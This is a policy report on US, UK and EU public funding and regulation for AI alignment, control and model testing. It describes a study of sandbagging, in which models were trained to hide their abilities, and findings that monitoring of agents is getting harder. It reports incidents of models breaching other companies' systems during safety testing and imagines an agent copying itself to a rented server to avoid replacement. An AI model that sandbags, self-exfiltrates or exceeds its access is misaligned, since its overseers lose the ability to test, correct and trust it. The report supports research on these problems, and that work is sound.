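The challenge closest to alignment is to build a model that follows its operator's intent and defers to people when its goals or circumstances change. DARPA describes two ways this can fail. The training objective may not capture what people wanted, or the model may learn something that works during training but fails in a new situation. For example, a planning system that learned paved roads are safe, because they were in every training example, may confidently send a convoy down a mined one. DARPA wants models that recognise when they face a situation they can't handle and stop to ask for guidance. It also wants tests that give outsiders evidence of this, because a model's own assurance would be worth little.

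The containment challenge concerns what safety researchers usually mean by control, which is limiting an agent's actions, permissions and access to information while still letting it do useful work. It assumes that the agent may not be trustworthy, in part because its learned goals may differ from what its operator intends. Checking every action in advance would make many agents too slow, so DARPA suggests requiring approval only for high-stakes actions and auditing the rest.

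Another challenge is to build safety tests that predict how an agent will behave in real use, even when it can tell that it is being tested. DARPA asks for tests that change over time, introduce sudden disruptions and look for deception or drifting goals. It also wants estimates of rare but catastrophic failures as well as average performance. Progress on these tests would help AI safety institutes.

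The interpretability area includes the problem of how to evaluate scientific work by AI systems that know more than human experts, though this belongs more naturally under oversight. The hallucination task in China's Major Program mainly covers errors that an expert could recognise, whereas DARPA also asks what to do when nobody has a clear right answer to compare with. DARPA's suggestions include better ways to collect expert judgments, AI-assisted evaluation, and tests of whether the AI evaluators are reliable.

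### Control for military users

In the report, AI control means techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent". This includes ways to specify goals, prevent unintended behaviour, correct a system quickly and extend human oversight as systems become more capable. The definition therefore covers alignment and oversight as well as control in the narrower sense, so the programme includes alignment even though DARPA doesn't list it as a research area.

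The military purpose has some advantages for this research. Armed forces have to certify equipment on which lives depend, so DARPA keeps asking for evidence that an outsider can check, whereas a company can sell a chatbot that is right most of the time. Defence agencies are also used to planning for components that may have failed or been compromised by an enemy, which is useful for dealing with a model that might be misaligned. One aim of the report is also to lay the groundwork for human control over future, more capable systems.

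But the "human intent" in DARPA's definition is mostly the operator's. The report doesn't address whose values should prevail if an operator's orders conflict with the law or the public interest. The definition also doesn't rule out the malicious operator that *Misalignment or misuse?* warned about.

DARPA also takes rapid deployment for granted. The report says national security systems must be able to act faster than traditional human oversight allows, which safety researchers would usually call a hazard. Several challenges require safeguards that don't reduce a system's performance on its mission. DARPA states that the benefits of systems that keep learning in the field outweigh the risks, even though an enemy could gradually corrupt them. None of the 15 challenges addresses which uses should wait until the research succeeds.

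The eligibility rules could narrow the field further. Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead projects. Other foreign researchers can join in lesser roles but need approval before the pitch stage. National laboratories cannot take part. Some restriction is normal for defence research, but it seems harder to justify when the results will be openly available and machine-learning groups at US universities include many foreign researchers.

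Supporters see AI Forge as a way to get safety research used. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a LessWrong post, calls the work a "crucial step" towards deploying alignment research in government and military applications. Matthew Marge, who manages the programme, argues that it combines resources that companies and universities each lack on their own. In DARPA's launch statement, he says that companies have the large models and computing power, while universities provide deep research and future talent.

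DARPA also tells companies that participants can gain credibility in national security and help shape how the next generation of AI systems is verified. Their knowledge would improve the research, but companies that sell AI to the government would be helping to design the tests their own products have to pass. Publishing the results openly would offer some protection, because outsiders could see where a test was too easy.

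### CAISI's work and budget

CAISI, part of the US standards institute NIST, is the former US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration founded in November 2023. According to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025 and told it to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

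CAISI's access to models depends on voluntary agreements. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before and after release. ExecutiveGov (2026) reported that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with reduced safeguards so that testers can find out what a model can do. According to NIST, CAISI has also signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops ways to study data and models without copying them.

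The budget is small for this much work. House members (2026) wrote in an April 2026 letter that Congress had provided $55 million for NIST's AI work in the 2026 budget year, with $10 million for CAISI. They asked for full funding and listed interpretability among the work that deserved support.

The administration has asked for a much larger CAISI in 2027. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a July hearing, gives a new total of $27 million for AI work at NIST, with 34 additional posts. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives $28 million, up from $11 million. The difference probably comes from about $1 million in general adjustments that the committee counts separately.

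Most of the increase would fund evaluations of American and foreign systems. Another $5 million would fund researching and publishing evaluations of frontier models and promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values". Gates and Szakal list tests for cyber, chemical and biological threats, analysis of Chinese models, and assessments of how far AI has progressed. These evaluations are useful for safety, but they mostly measure what a model can do. CAISI's clearest connection to alignment research is its role in AI Forge.

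The same budget request would cut funding for NIST, which houses CAISI, by 28%, even excluding one-off projects that Congress added in 2026. It would also cut funding for NSF, a partner in AI Forge and a major funder of computer science at US universities, from $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion. If Congress agreed, the harm to university research could easily outweigh the benefit of the roughly $16 million added to CAISI. Congress often rejects such cuts, though, and the first House draft gave NIST more than the administration had requested.

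### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, the day after the AI Forge launch, President Trump signed an executive order that moved part of model evaluation towards the intelligence agencies. The Action Plan had recommended that CAISI lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The three agencies must consult NIST through the commerce secretary, but the order doesn't mention CAISI.

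Developers that choose to take part can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. Earlier drafts of the order had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order states that the section containing these provisions does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

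The assessments' most important limit for safety research is that they cover only cyber capabilities. A benchmark can show that a model can break into a computer network, but not whether it would do so without instructions. Whether models would do this became an urgent question within weeks. In August, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that Meta had become the third major developer, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to disclose that one of its models had breached another company's systems during safety testing. The order funds no research on such behaviour. Under its only provision on grants, the budget office is to look for existing money for AI that detects software vulnerabilities.

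The order also led to a dispute over how much the public should know. Later in June, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the administration implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described the pause as part of a White House fight over who reviews the most powerful models.

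Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected in a 30 June letter, which his office published as *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). He supported the NSA's involvement and praised its cybersecurity expertise, but argued that CAISI's reports help American researchers and developers, and that its work on DeepSeek had warned businesses about security flaws in Chinese models. His letter shows that published evaluations have support from people who mainly want the United States to win the AI race.

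Any pause was short or partial. On 23 July, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), which covers a Chinese model. NIST also lists CAISI evaluations of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, both from the Chinese company Z.ai, which released GLM-5.3 in mid-August. In late 2024, under its old name, CAISI had also published joint tests of American models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

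American models now go through a more secretive process. The White House finished its voluntary framework for testing in August but decided to share the details only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open models. The leading Chinese models are mostly open, so the public can read the government's findings on several of them but not its assessments of the leading American models.

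There are good reasons to keep the material in a cyber test secret, and perhaps some of the results. Published questions could help attackers, and a developer that knew them could train a model to pass. These reasons don't explain why the rules for taking part should be secret too. Smaller developers have complained about the secret rules, and Nolan reports that critics worry the government may be quietly deciding which companies get a head start.

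The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues more broadly that cuts to agencies, contradictory views on regulation and openness to outside interests have weakened trust in the administration's ability to oversee AI risks. Its examples include what it calls a chaotic federal ban on foreigners using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It recommends bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. The NSA and other agencies would still make the final decision. It also recommends that NIST publish the criteria for choosing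 trusted partners. Both proposals are practical and would make the testing more credible, but it would still cover only cyber capabilities.

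## The United Kingdom: a state institute that funds alignment research

The British government explicitly funds alignment research. The AI Security Institute, a state body with its own scientists, and its partners have put £27 million into about 60 outside projects since 2025. A separate agency, ARIA, runs a £59 million programme on mathematical guarantees for AI. But the institute can test unreleased models only when companies agree, and it has not held the second round of alignment grants it promised for summer 2026.

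### From one sentence to an institute

Britain's National AI Strategy of September 2021 was a ten-year plan, mostly about investment, skills and regulation. In one sentence, the government said it took the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. It asked officials to assess long-term safety and to work with researchers on catastrophic risks, but did not set up a research programme.

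In April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, the government gave an initial £100 million to a taskforce on foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots. The taskforce was originally meant to build up British AI capacity as well as make AI safe, but under its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, it hired AI researchers and concentrated on safety. In November 2023, the month of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the government turned it into the AI Safety Institute. Other countries soon set up similar institutes, and the British institute later joined them in an international network. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, had tested more than 30 advanced models by the time it published *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

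The AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, written by the technology investor Matt Clifford, was mainly about growth. Most of its 50 recommendations were on computing power, data and getting businesses and public services to use AI. One was to keep supporting the institute and expand its research, including on model evaluation and "foundational" safety. The government promised to take all 50 forward.

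None of these documents is a law, and none required an alignment fund. The fund came out of an institute that ministers had created by executive decision and staffed with people who cared about alignment. That made it quick to build, but it also means a minister can change the institute's purpose just by announcing the change.

### What the new name changed

In February 2025, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to carry out cyberattacks or develop chemical or biological weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It would also form a team with the Home Office, the interior ministry, to study how criminals use AI.

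The change narrowed the institute's work on social harms but did not end it. A grant scheme on "systemic" safety, which the government had announced in 2024, went ahead and supports research on AI in settings such as healthcare and energy grids. *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects* (Cummings, 2026) puts the scheme's total at about £4 million. A newer scheme, the Challenge Fund, fits the institute's new name better. According to the institute's *Grants* page, it offers up to £200,000 per project for work on problems such as cyberattacks, misuse and attempts to get past a model's safeguards.

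Alignment research grew after the renaming. Less than six months later, the institute launched the Alignment Project and called alignment "one of the most urgent technical challenges of our time", as quoted in Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025). But the new name affected how the institute describes the subject. Its call for proposals is about AI systems whose actions "pose risks to our collective security". A researcher who studies deception would easily fit that description, but one who studies whose values an AI system should follow would find it hard.

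### The Alignment Project

The fund opened on 30 July 2025 with £15 million. Its first backers included UK Research and Innovation (the main public research funder), ARIA, Canada's AI safety institute, the charity Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI safety institute and several others had joined by February 2026, bringing the total to £27 million, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The announcement does not break down the rest, so British taxpayers' share cannot be calculated from it.

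The £27 million is still a large sum for this field. Transformer calculated in *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder, supported about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. At the exchange rate in that article, £27 million is about $36 million, or 9% of Fox's upper limit for the world's yearly alignment spending, although the grants will presumably be spent over more than one year.

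The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* asks applicants to address one of two questions:

1. How can people prevent AI systems from doing dangerous things, even when the systems may try to?
2. How can people design AI systems that do not try in the first place?

The first question is about control and the second about alignment. The agenda groups problems by academic discipline, roughly from most theoretical to most experimental, so that an economist or cognitive scientist can go straight to the problems that suit them. The institute hopes to attract people who have never worked on AI safety.

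Applicants could come from universities, non-profits or companies in any country, whereas only US citizens and permanent residents can lead an AI Forge project. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes two stages of selection. Applicants first sent a short proposal, which assessors judged on relevance, feasibility, originality, likely use and the quality of the team. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to improve their plans with an expert assigned by the institute. A panel that did not include these experts assessed the final versions.

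The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, which is at most 7.5% of all applications and more than half of the shortlist. The institute had allowed one week for the first assessment and promised decisions by 19 November 2025. The government announced the awards on 20 February 2026, and the number of applications may well explain part of the delay.

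Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, and the average is about £450,000 if the whole £27 million went to the 60 projects. Successful teams can also get computing power. CIFAR, the research organisation that manages Canada's share, put this at up to £5 million in Amazon cloud credits. The institute normally pays monthly for work already done, after the team reports its progress. A university can easily wait for the money, but a group of two or three people may be unable to pay salaries in the meantime. The institute can make one advance payment in exceptional cases.

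### Three of the funded projects

LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is studying whether an AI system can be useful without having aims of its own. Its "Scientist AI" has two main parts, one that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, though this helps only if the messages reflect what the system is actually doing. LawZero trains the checker to act on its own as little as possible. Another component tracks where web information came from and how far to trust it, so that the system is less likely to treat opinions as facts or to copy bad human behaviour.

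A group led by the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT asks which rules and incentives would lead AI systems to behave well. Economists have long studied how to deal with people whose aims and knowledge are hidden, for example in auctions. With AI, designers can also decide what the system remembers. A company could build a negotiating agent that forgets a client's confidential figures once the deal is done, whereas a human negotiator can't forget on demand. The group is studying what such "memory design" could achieve and how a system's behaviour changes as it adapts to its users.

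At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are studying whether researchers can predict what kind of model a training run will produce. Many different settings of a model's internal numbers can score well, and it is hard to predict which of them the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts those numbers, will reach. Silverstein helped develop an optimiser whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which might let researchers steer training towards an aligned solution instead of a simpler, misaligned one. The team will also test whether a related change speeds up training and improves performance. AI companies would want those improvements anyway, so of the three projects, this one is the most open to the objection that public money is subsidising product development.

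### Who advises, who pays and what comes next

Bengio also sits on the panel of expert advisers that guides the fund's research focus, according to the AI Security Institute's website. The guidance leaves the assessment of proposals to a separate panel and to the funders, so his role does not show that LawZero received special treatment. The field is so small that a fund that wants the best-known specialists as advisers will often find that their organisations also want grants. It would help if the institute published how it handles such conflicts.

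The companies' role raises a similar problem, because the guidance lets each funder score applications by its own criteria, and several of the funders sell AI models or the computing power to run them. They might favour research that fits their existing methods over research that could show those methods to be inadequate. OpenAI and Microsoft probably had less opportunity to act on such a preference in the first round, because the institute announced them as partners only when it announced the winners.

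In February 2026, both the institute and the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round for the summer. The AI Security Institute later updated the fund's main web page, *The Alignment Project*, to say that a second round in 2026 is "unlikely", without giving a reason. The institute still expects to offer other academic grants. A gap of a year or more matters for this kind of fund because the scientists it attracted from other fields may return to subjects with steadier funding.

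The first projects have had less than a year, so it is too early to expect many results.

### The institute's own research

The institute employs more than 100 technical staff, some of whom came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Part of their alignment work is theoretical. Andrea Lincoln of Boston University, one of the fund's advisers, credits the institute with trying to produce alignment methods with provable guarantees. Much of the other alignment work examines whether people can still find out what a model can do and what it is doing.

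A model may hide what it can do from the people testing it, which is known as "sandbagging". In a study published in December 2025, the AI Security Institute compared ten ways to detect this. One team of researchers prepared five models, training some of them to perform below their ability under certain conditions. A second team tried to identify these models by studying their answers, examining their internal workings or training them further.

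The second team could not reliably tell the two kinds of model apart. The most useful method was to train a model briefly on the task, which brought hidden abilities back even when the researchers had only one correct example. But the same training also improved some of the honest models, so an improvement did not prove that a model had hidden anything. Researchers had taught the other models to underperform, and a model that learned to do so by itself might behave differently. Still, the lesson for governments is that testers who can only send questions to a model may miss dangerous abilities, so they also need permission to train it.

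The institute has also moved from predicting that oversight will get harder to measuring it. For *Loss of Oversight*, the May 2026 report, Taylor and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, governments, charities and universities, and combined their views with published research and the institute's own analysis. Expert opinion can identify possible problems but can't show how fast they are developing.

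The AI Security Institute published direct evidence on 2 December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which draws on its tests of models before release. Companies commonly monitor an AI agent by having another agent read its actions and the text in which it plans them. The institute found that several properties that make this possible are weakening. It points to recent incidents in which agents did not behave as intended, including one during its own testing, and concludes that "Alignment is not solved". These findings are also bad news for projects that rely on reasoning people can read, such as LawZero's Scientist AI, although its design might prove more dependable than today's commercial models.

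### Safeguarded AI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a public body that funds risky, long-term research and gives its programme directors unusual freedom. It announced Safeguarded AI in 2024 with £59 million, more than twice what the Alignment Project has raised. The programme aims to calculate in advance how likely an AI system is to fail, as engineers do for bridges and aircraft.

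The method has four steps. Suppose an operator wants an AI system to balance supply and demand on an electricity grid.

1. Experts, with help from AI, write a mathematical model of the grid, including what they are unsure about.
2. They write down what must not happen, for example that a hospital loses power.
3. An AI system proposes a way to run the grid, together with a proof that it is safe enough.
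4. A much simpler program checks the proof, and the operator uses the proposal only if it passes.

The proof has to establish that

$$P_M(\text{plan } A \text{ breaks rule } S) \le \varepsilon$$

where *M* is the mathematical model of the grid, *A* is the AI system's plan, *S* is the safety rule and ε is the highest risk that people are willing to accept, perhaps one in a million per year. The attraction of this design is that nobody has to trust the AI system that wrote the plan. A misaligned system could propose something dangerous, but it could not produce a valid proof that the plan was safe, provided that the model and the rule were right.

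The main weakness is that the guarantee applies only to the grid in the model. If the experts left out floods or sabotage, the real grid could fail even though the proof was correct. Safety rules are also much easier to write for a grid than for a general assistant. Nobody knows how to define "don't manipulate the user" mathematically, or how to model everyone the assistant might talk to. Safeguarded AI is therefore more promising for power networks, factories and similar systems than for the chatbots and agents that the institute tests.

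ARIA originally planned a new laboratory for the machine-learning part of the programme. In late 2025, as commercial AI became better at mathematics, ARIA seems to have moved away from this plan and focused more on tools for writing models and checking proofs. If so, the change makes sense, because a small public laboratory would struggle to keep up with AI companies, and those companies have less reason to build the checking tools. The change also makes the programme more dependent on the companies' models, but a reliable proof checker should make that dependence less dangerous.

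### Access, legal powers and money

The institute says it has priority access to the leading models, but it depends on companies for this and has no legal power to demand it. The weakness became obvious in September 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, with the institute until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this was American policy for every new frontier model, though the British institute had often tested models before their release. The companies launched the three models on 22 September. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

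The interruption seems to have been short. On 12 October, ministers confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models after work with developers and the US government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). But the three models had already been on sale for almost three weeks, so the results could still be used to warn users but not to influence the decision to release.

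A legal power to compel access would protect the institute from a company that lost interest. It would help less against another government, because a company that Washington had told to wait would have to disobey one of the two governments. Supporters of the voluntary system can also argue that testers get more from cooperation than from compulsion. The sandbagging study suggests that good tests require unusually deep access, and a company that resented a legal order might provide only the minimum. Still, the argument for cooperation has been weaker since September, when two companies that had helped fund the Alignment Project reportedly held back their models.

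The government has begun to consider whether the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and related rules should cover loss of control over AI systems, and how companies could report serious incidents and near misses. Neither measure would give the institute a right to test models before release.

Alignment research depends less on this access than testing does. The institute's researchers made their own models for the sandbagging study, and the economists at Yale and MIT may not need unreleased models. Anyone can study open models without asking permission. A lack of access most hinders research on problems that appear only in the most capable systems, and these may include the most important problems.

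The other common objection is that British sums are tiny compared with what companies spend. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says that OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in AI credits to one new British biosecurity laboratory. That is more than seven times the value of the whole Alignment Project. Credits cost a company less than their face value, but the gap is still large. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) also reports that rapid releases and rising computing costs are putting evaluators under pressure everywhere.

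This objection is not decisive, because the institute isn't trying to match the companies' research. It mostly funds theory, people from other disciplines and independent tests, where the case for public money is strongest. The lack of a second funding round is a more serious problem than the size of the first.

In October 2026, the Treasury announced an additional £120 million for the institute to test new systems, do research and develop technical standards. The announcement does not set aside any of this money for alignment, though less than a quarter of it would pay for another funding round as large as the first.

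### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that countries must agree on the principle that people must always keep control of AI systems. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out his plan. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

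His reason was that AI systems may soon be able to develop their successors with little or no human involvement. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the same day, reports that AI agents already write code and run experiments for the companies that build them. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas, but people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. The institute considers it uncertain how far or how fast AI will take over this remaining work. If it does, new abilities could arrive faster than anyone can test them.

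The AI Security Institute (2026) was blunter in a letter to Burnham on 29 November. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell, as telling him that nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently does what its developers intend. They also saw "no reliable evidence" that current techniques could make more capable systems safe. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the institute described current safety methods as having "significant limitations".

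Burnham wants countries to agree on four "guardrails":

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

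Governments could act on openness and independent checks fairly soon, because these mainly require rules and trained staff. But the first guardrail requires both alignment and oversight, and the institute had just told the prime minister that no known method achieves alignment. A government can promise this guardrail only if researchers make progress or companies hold back systems that fail to meet it.

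The Compact included no new research money. The announcement refers to £500 million from the October Budget for testing frontier AI, strengthening cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from an earlier spending review. The institute's £120 million is probably part of the £500 million. Burnham offered other countries the institute's expertise and asked companies to work with it, which will add to its workload. The institute is also due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

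Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs the support of the United States and China. Xi said in July that AI must always remain under human control, so agreement on the principle may come more easily. Independent checks will be harder to negotiate, given that the US government reportedly kept the newest American models from Britain, one of its closest allies, two months before Burnham's speech.

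## The European Union: the AI Act and public research funding

The European Union (EU) supports AI safety research mainly through regulation that makes companies need it. The AI Act, a 2024 law whose rules have applied in stages since 2025, requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risk of people losing control of those models. Nobody can yet reliably make some of the measurements this requires. The EU's plans for developing AI focus on computing power and adoption, and its calls for research proposals that name safety topics offer much less money.

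### How a law can create demand for research

China's safety framework is voluntary, but the AI Act binds any company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a copy of the central provision, sets out four duties for developers whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. They must:

- evaluate the model with methods "reflecting the state of the art", including deliberate attacks on it
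- assess and reduce systemic risks
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and its hardware against cyberattacks

The phrase "state of the art" creates the most demand for research. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which explains how a company can meet these duties, defines the phrase as the forefront of research and technology, beyond best practice. If a university publishes a better test for deception, a company that keeps using an older one may therefore fall short of the Code. The Code also requires independent outside testers in most cases, which gives testing organisations paying customers.

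### Which models the duties cover

The Act presumes that a model belongs in the top category if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A common rule of thumb for the amount of computation is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 17 trillion tokens needs about 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the line. In early 2025, the European Commission, the EU's executive, said that a handful of companies developed such models.

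The threshold roughly indicates a model's capability and doesn't measure its alignment. It also becomes outdated quickly. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They warned, in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, and they asked the Commission to update it. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, still has the original figure. The Commission can change the threshold or designate a model below it if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

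The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a developer uses only for research before putting them on the market. This leaves a gap in the Act's coverage of loss of control, since an agent could escape from its developer's computers before it reaches the market. The Code partly fills the gap by asking companies to assess risks during development too.

### The Code of Practice and loss of control

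The Commission published the Code in July 2025, after independent experts spent nine months drafting it. Its safety and security chapter is voluntary, but a company that rejects it must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting the same legal duties. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign the Code.

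According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories must always assess four risks: loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The Code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The possible causes it lists are nearly all familiar topics in alignment research, and include misalignment with human intent or values, deception, power-seeking and resistance to changes in a model's goals.

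The Code's definition of loss of control is clear enough for a company to start work, but the term's meaning varies widely. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes a range from a model quickly copying itself out of its developer's systems to people gradually losing their influence. The Code is better suited to the first case, because people could lose influence gradually even if every model still had a working off switch. Apollo Research also finds that policymakers lack a shared, usable understanding of the term. The STAMP/STPA paper proposes using a safety engineering method that looks for causes in the whole system around the software, including its operators. This method might catch failures that testing the model alone would miss.

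### What one company would have to measure

Suppose a signatory wants to release an agent that manages other firms' computer networks. For loss of control, it would have to work through roughly these steps:

1. Write scenarios. In one, the agent might learn that its operator plans to replace it and copy itself to a rented server.
2. Test what the model can do, such as work alone, copy itself, evade oversight or recognise a test. The company would also study what the model tends to do, including whether it resists correction.
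3. Estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be.
4. Compare the results with risk levels that the company has defined in advance, allowing a safety margin.
5. Go ahead only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise, the company adds safeguards or holds the model back, and repeats the assessment.

The company then explains its decision in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The company must justify why the risk is acceptable and say under what conditions that justification would fail. It must supply at least five random samples from each relevant test and describe the limits of its safeguards. It must also state how it intends the model to behave, including which principles take priority. This last requirement is useful for alignment research because outsiders need to know what a company intends to tell whether its model behaves differently.

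Science can answer some of the company's questions much better than others.

| Question | Can tests answer it reliably? |
|---|---|
| Can the model work alone or copy itself? | Often, though a failed attempt may only mean that the testers used poor methods |
| Is it hiding abilities? | No, as the British institute's sandbagging study showed |
| Would it resist correction or seek power? | No, because the model may recognise the tests |
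| Does its written reasoning reveal its plans? | Only in part, and the British institute finds that this kind of monitoring is getting harder |
| How likely is loss of control overall? | No. The estimate depends on the answers above and on expert judgment |

The overall estimate shows why alignment is the hardest part. A company could break it down as

$$P(\text{loss of control}) = P(\text{able}) \times P(\text{tries} \mid \text{able}) \times P(\text{safeguards fail} \mid \text{able and tries})$$

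Tests of ability help with the first term, and research on control helps with the last. The middle term is about alignment. If the agent behaves well in all of 1,000 independent tests, a standard statistical rule puts its true failure rate below about 3 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. An agent that makes a million similar decisions a day could therefore fail up to 3,000 times daily. This figure assumes that the agent behaves the same way in real use as in tests, which the company needs to establish.

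The Code lets a company use a qualitative risk score such as "moderate" instead of a precise probability. The company must define its risk levels by what a model can do, and may also include what the model tends to do. Leaving tendencies optional is sensible as long as models are too weak to escape control, because their tendencies matter less then. Once a model is capable enough to escape, the company has to rely on evidence about alignment or safeguards, and the evidence about alignment is poor.

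The Code does address deception by requiring up-to-date techniques that minimise the risk of a model deceiving its testers. Testers should also have suitable access, which can include the model's internal workings and a version with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate time for most evaluations. That is enough to run an existing test carefully, but developing a reliable test for hidden goals would take much longer.

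### The timetable and the AI Office's powers

In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the law appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July and took effect three days later. The law's main delay is to the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applications or scoring loan applicants. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the delay doesn't directly affect the office's powers over general-purpose models.

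| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office can enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| August 2027 | Enforcement for models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for most high-risk uses |
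| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

The delay still matters for oversight research because the high-risk rules require companies to design systems that people can oversee, and companies now have longer before they must show that this works. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the amendments that delayed these rules also expand the AI Office's enforcement role.

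*Article 92* (European Commission) allows the office to evaluate an advanced model when a company's documents are insufficient or when it needs to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint outside experts and request access to the model, including its source code. Britain's institute has no such legal right. If the evaluation raises serious concern, *Article 93* (European Commission) allows the Commission to request safeguards or request that the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026).

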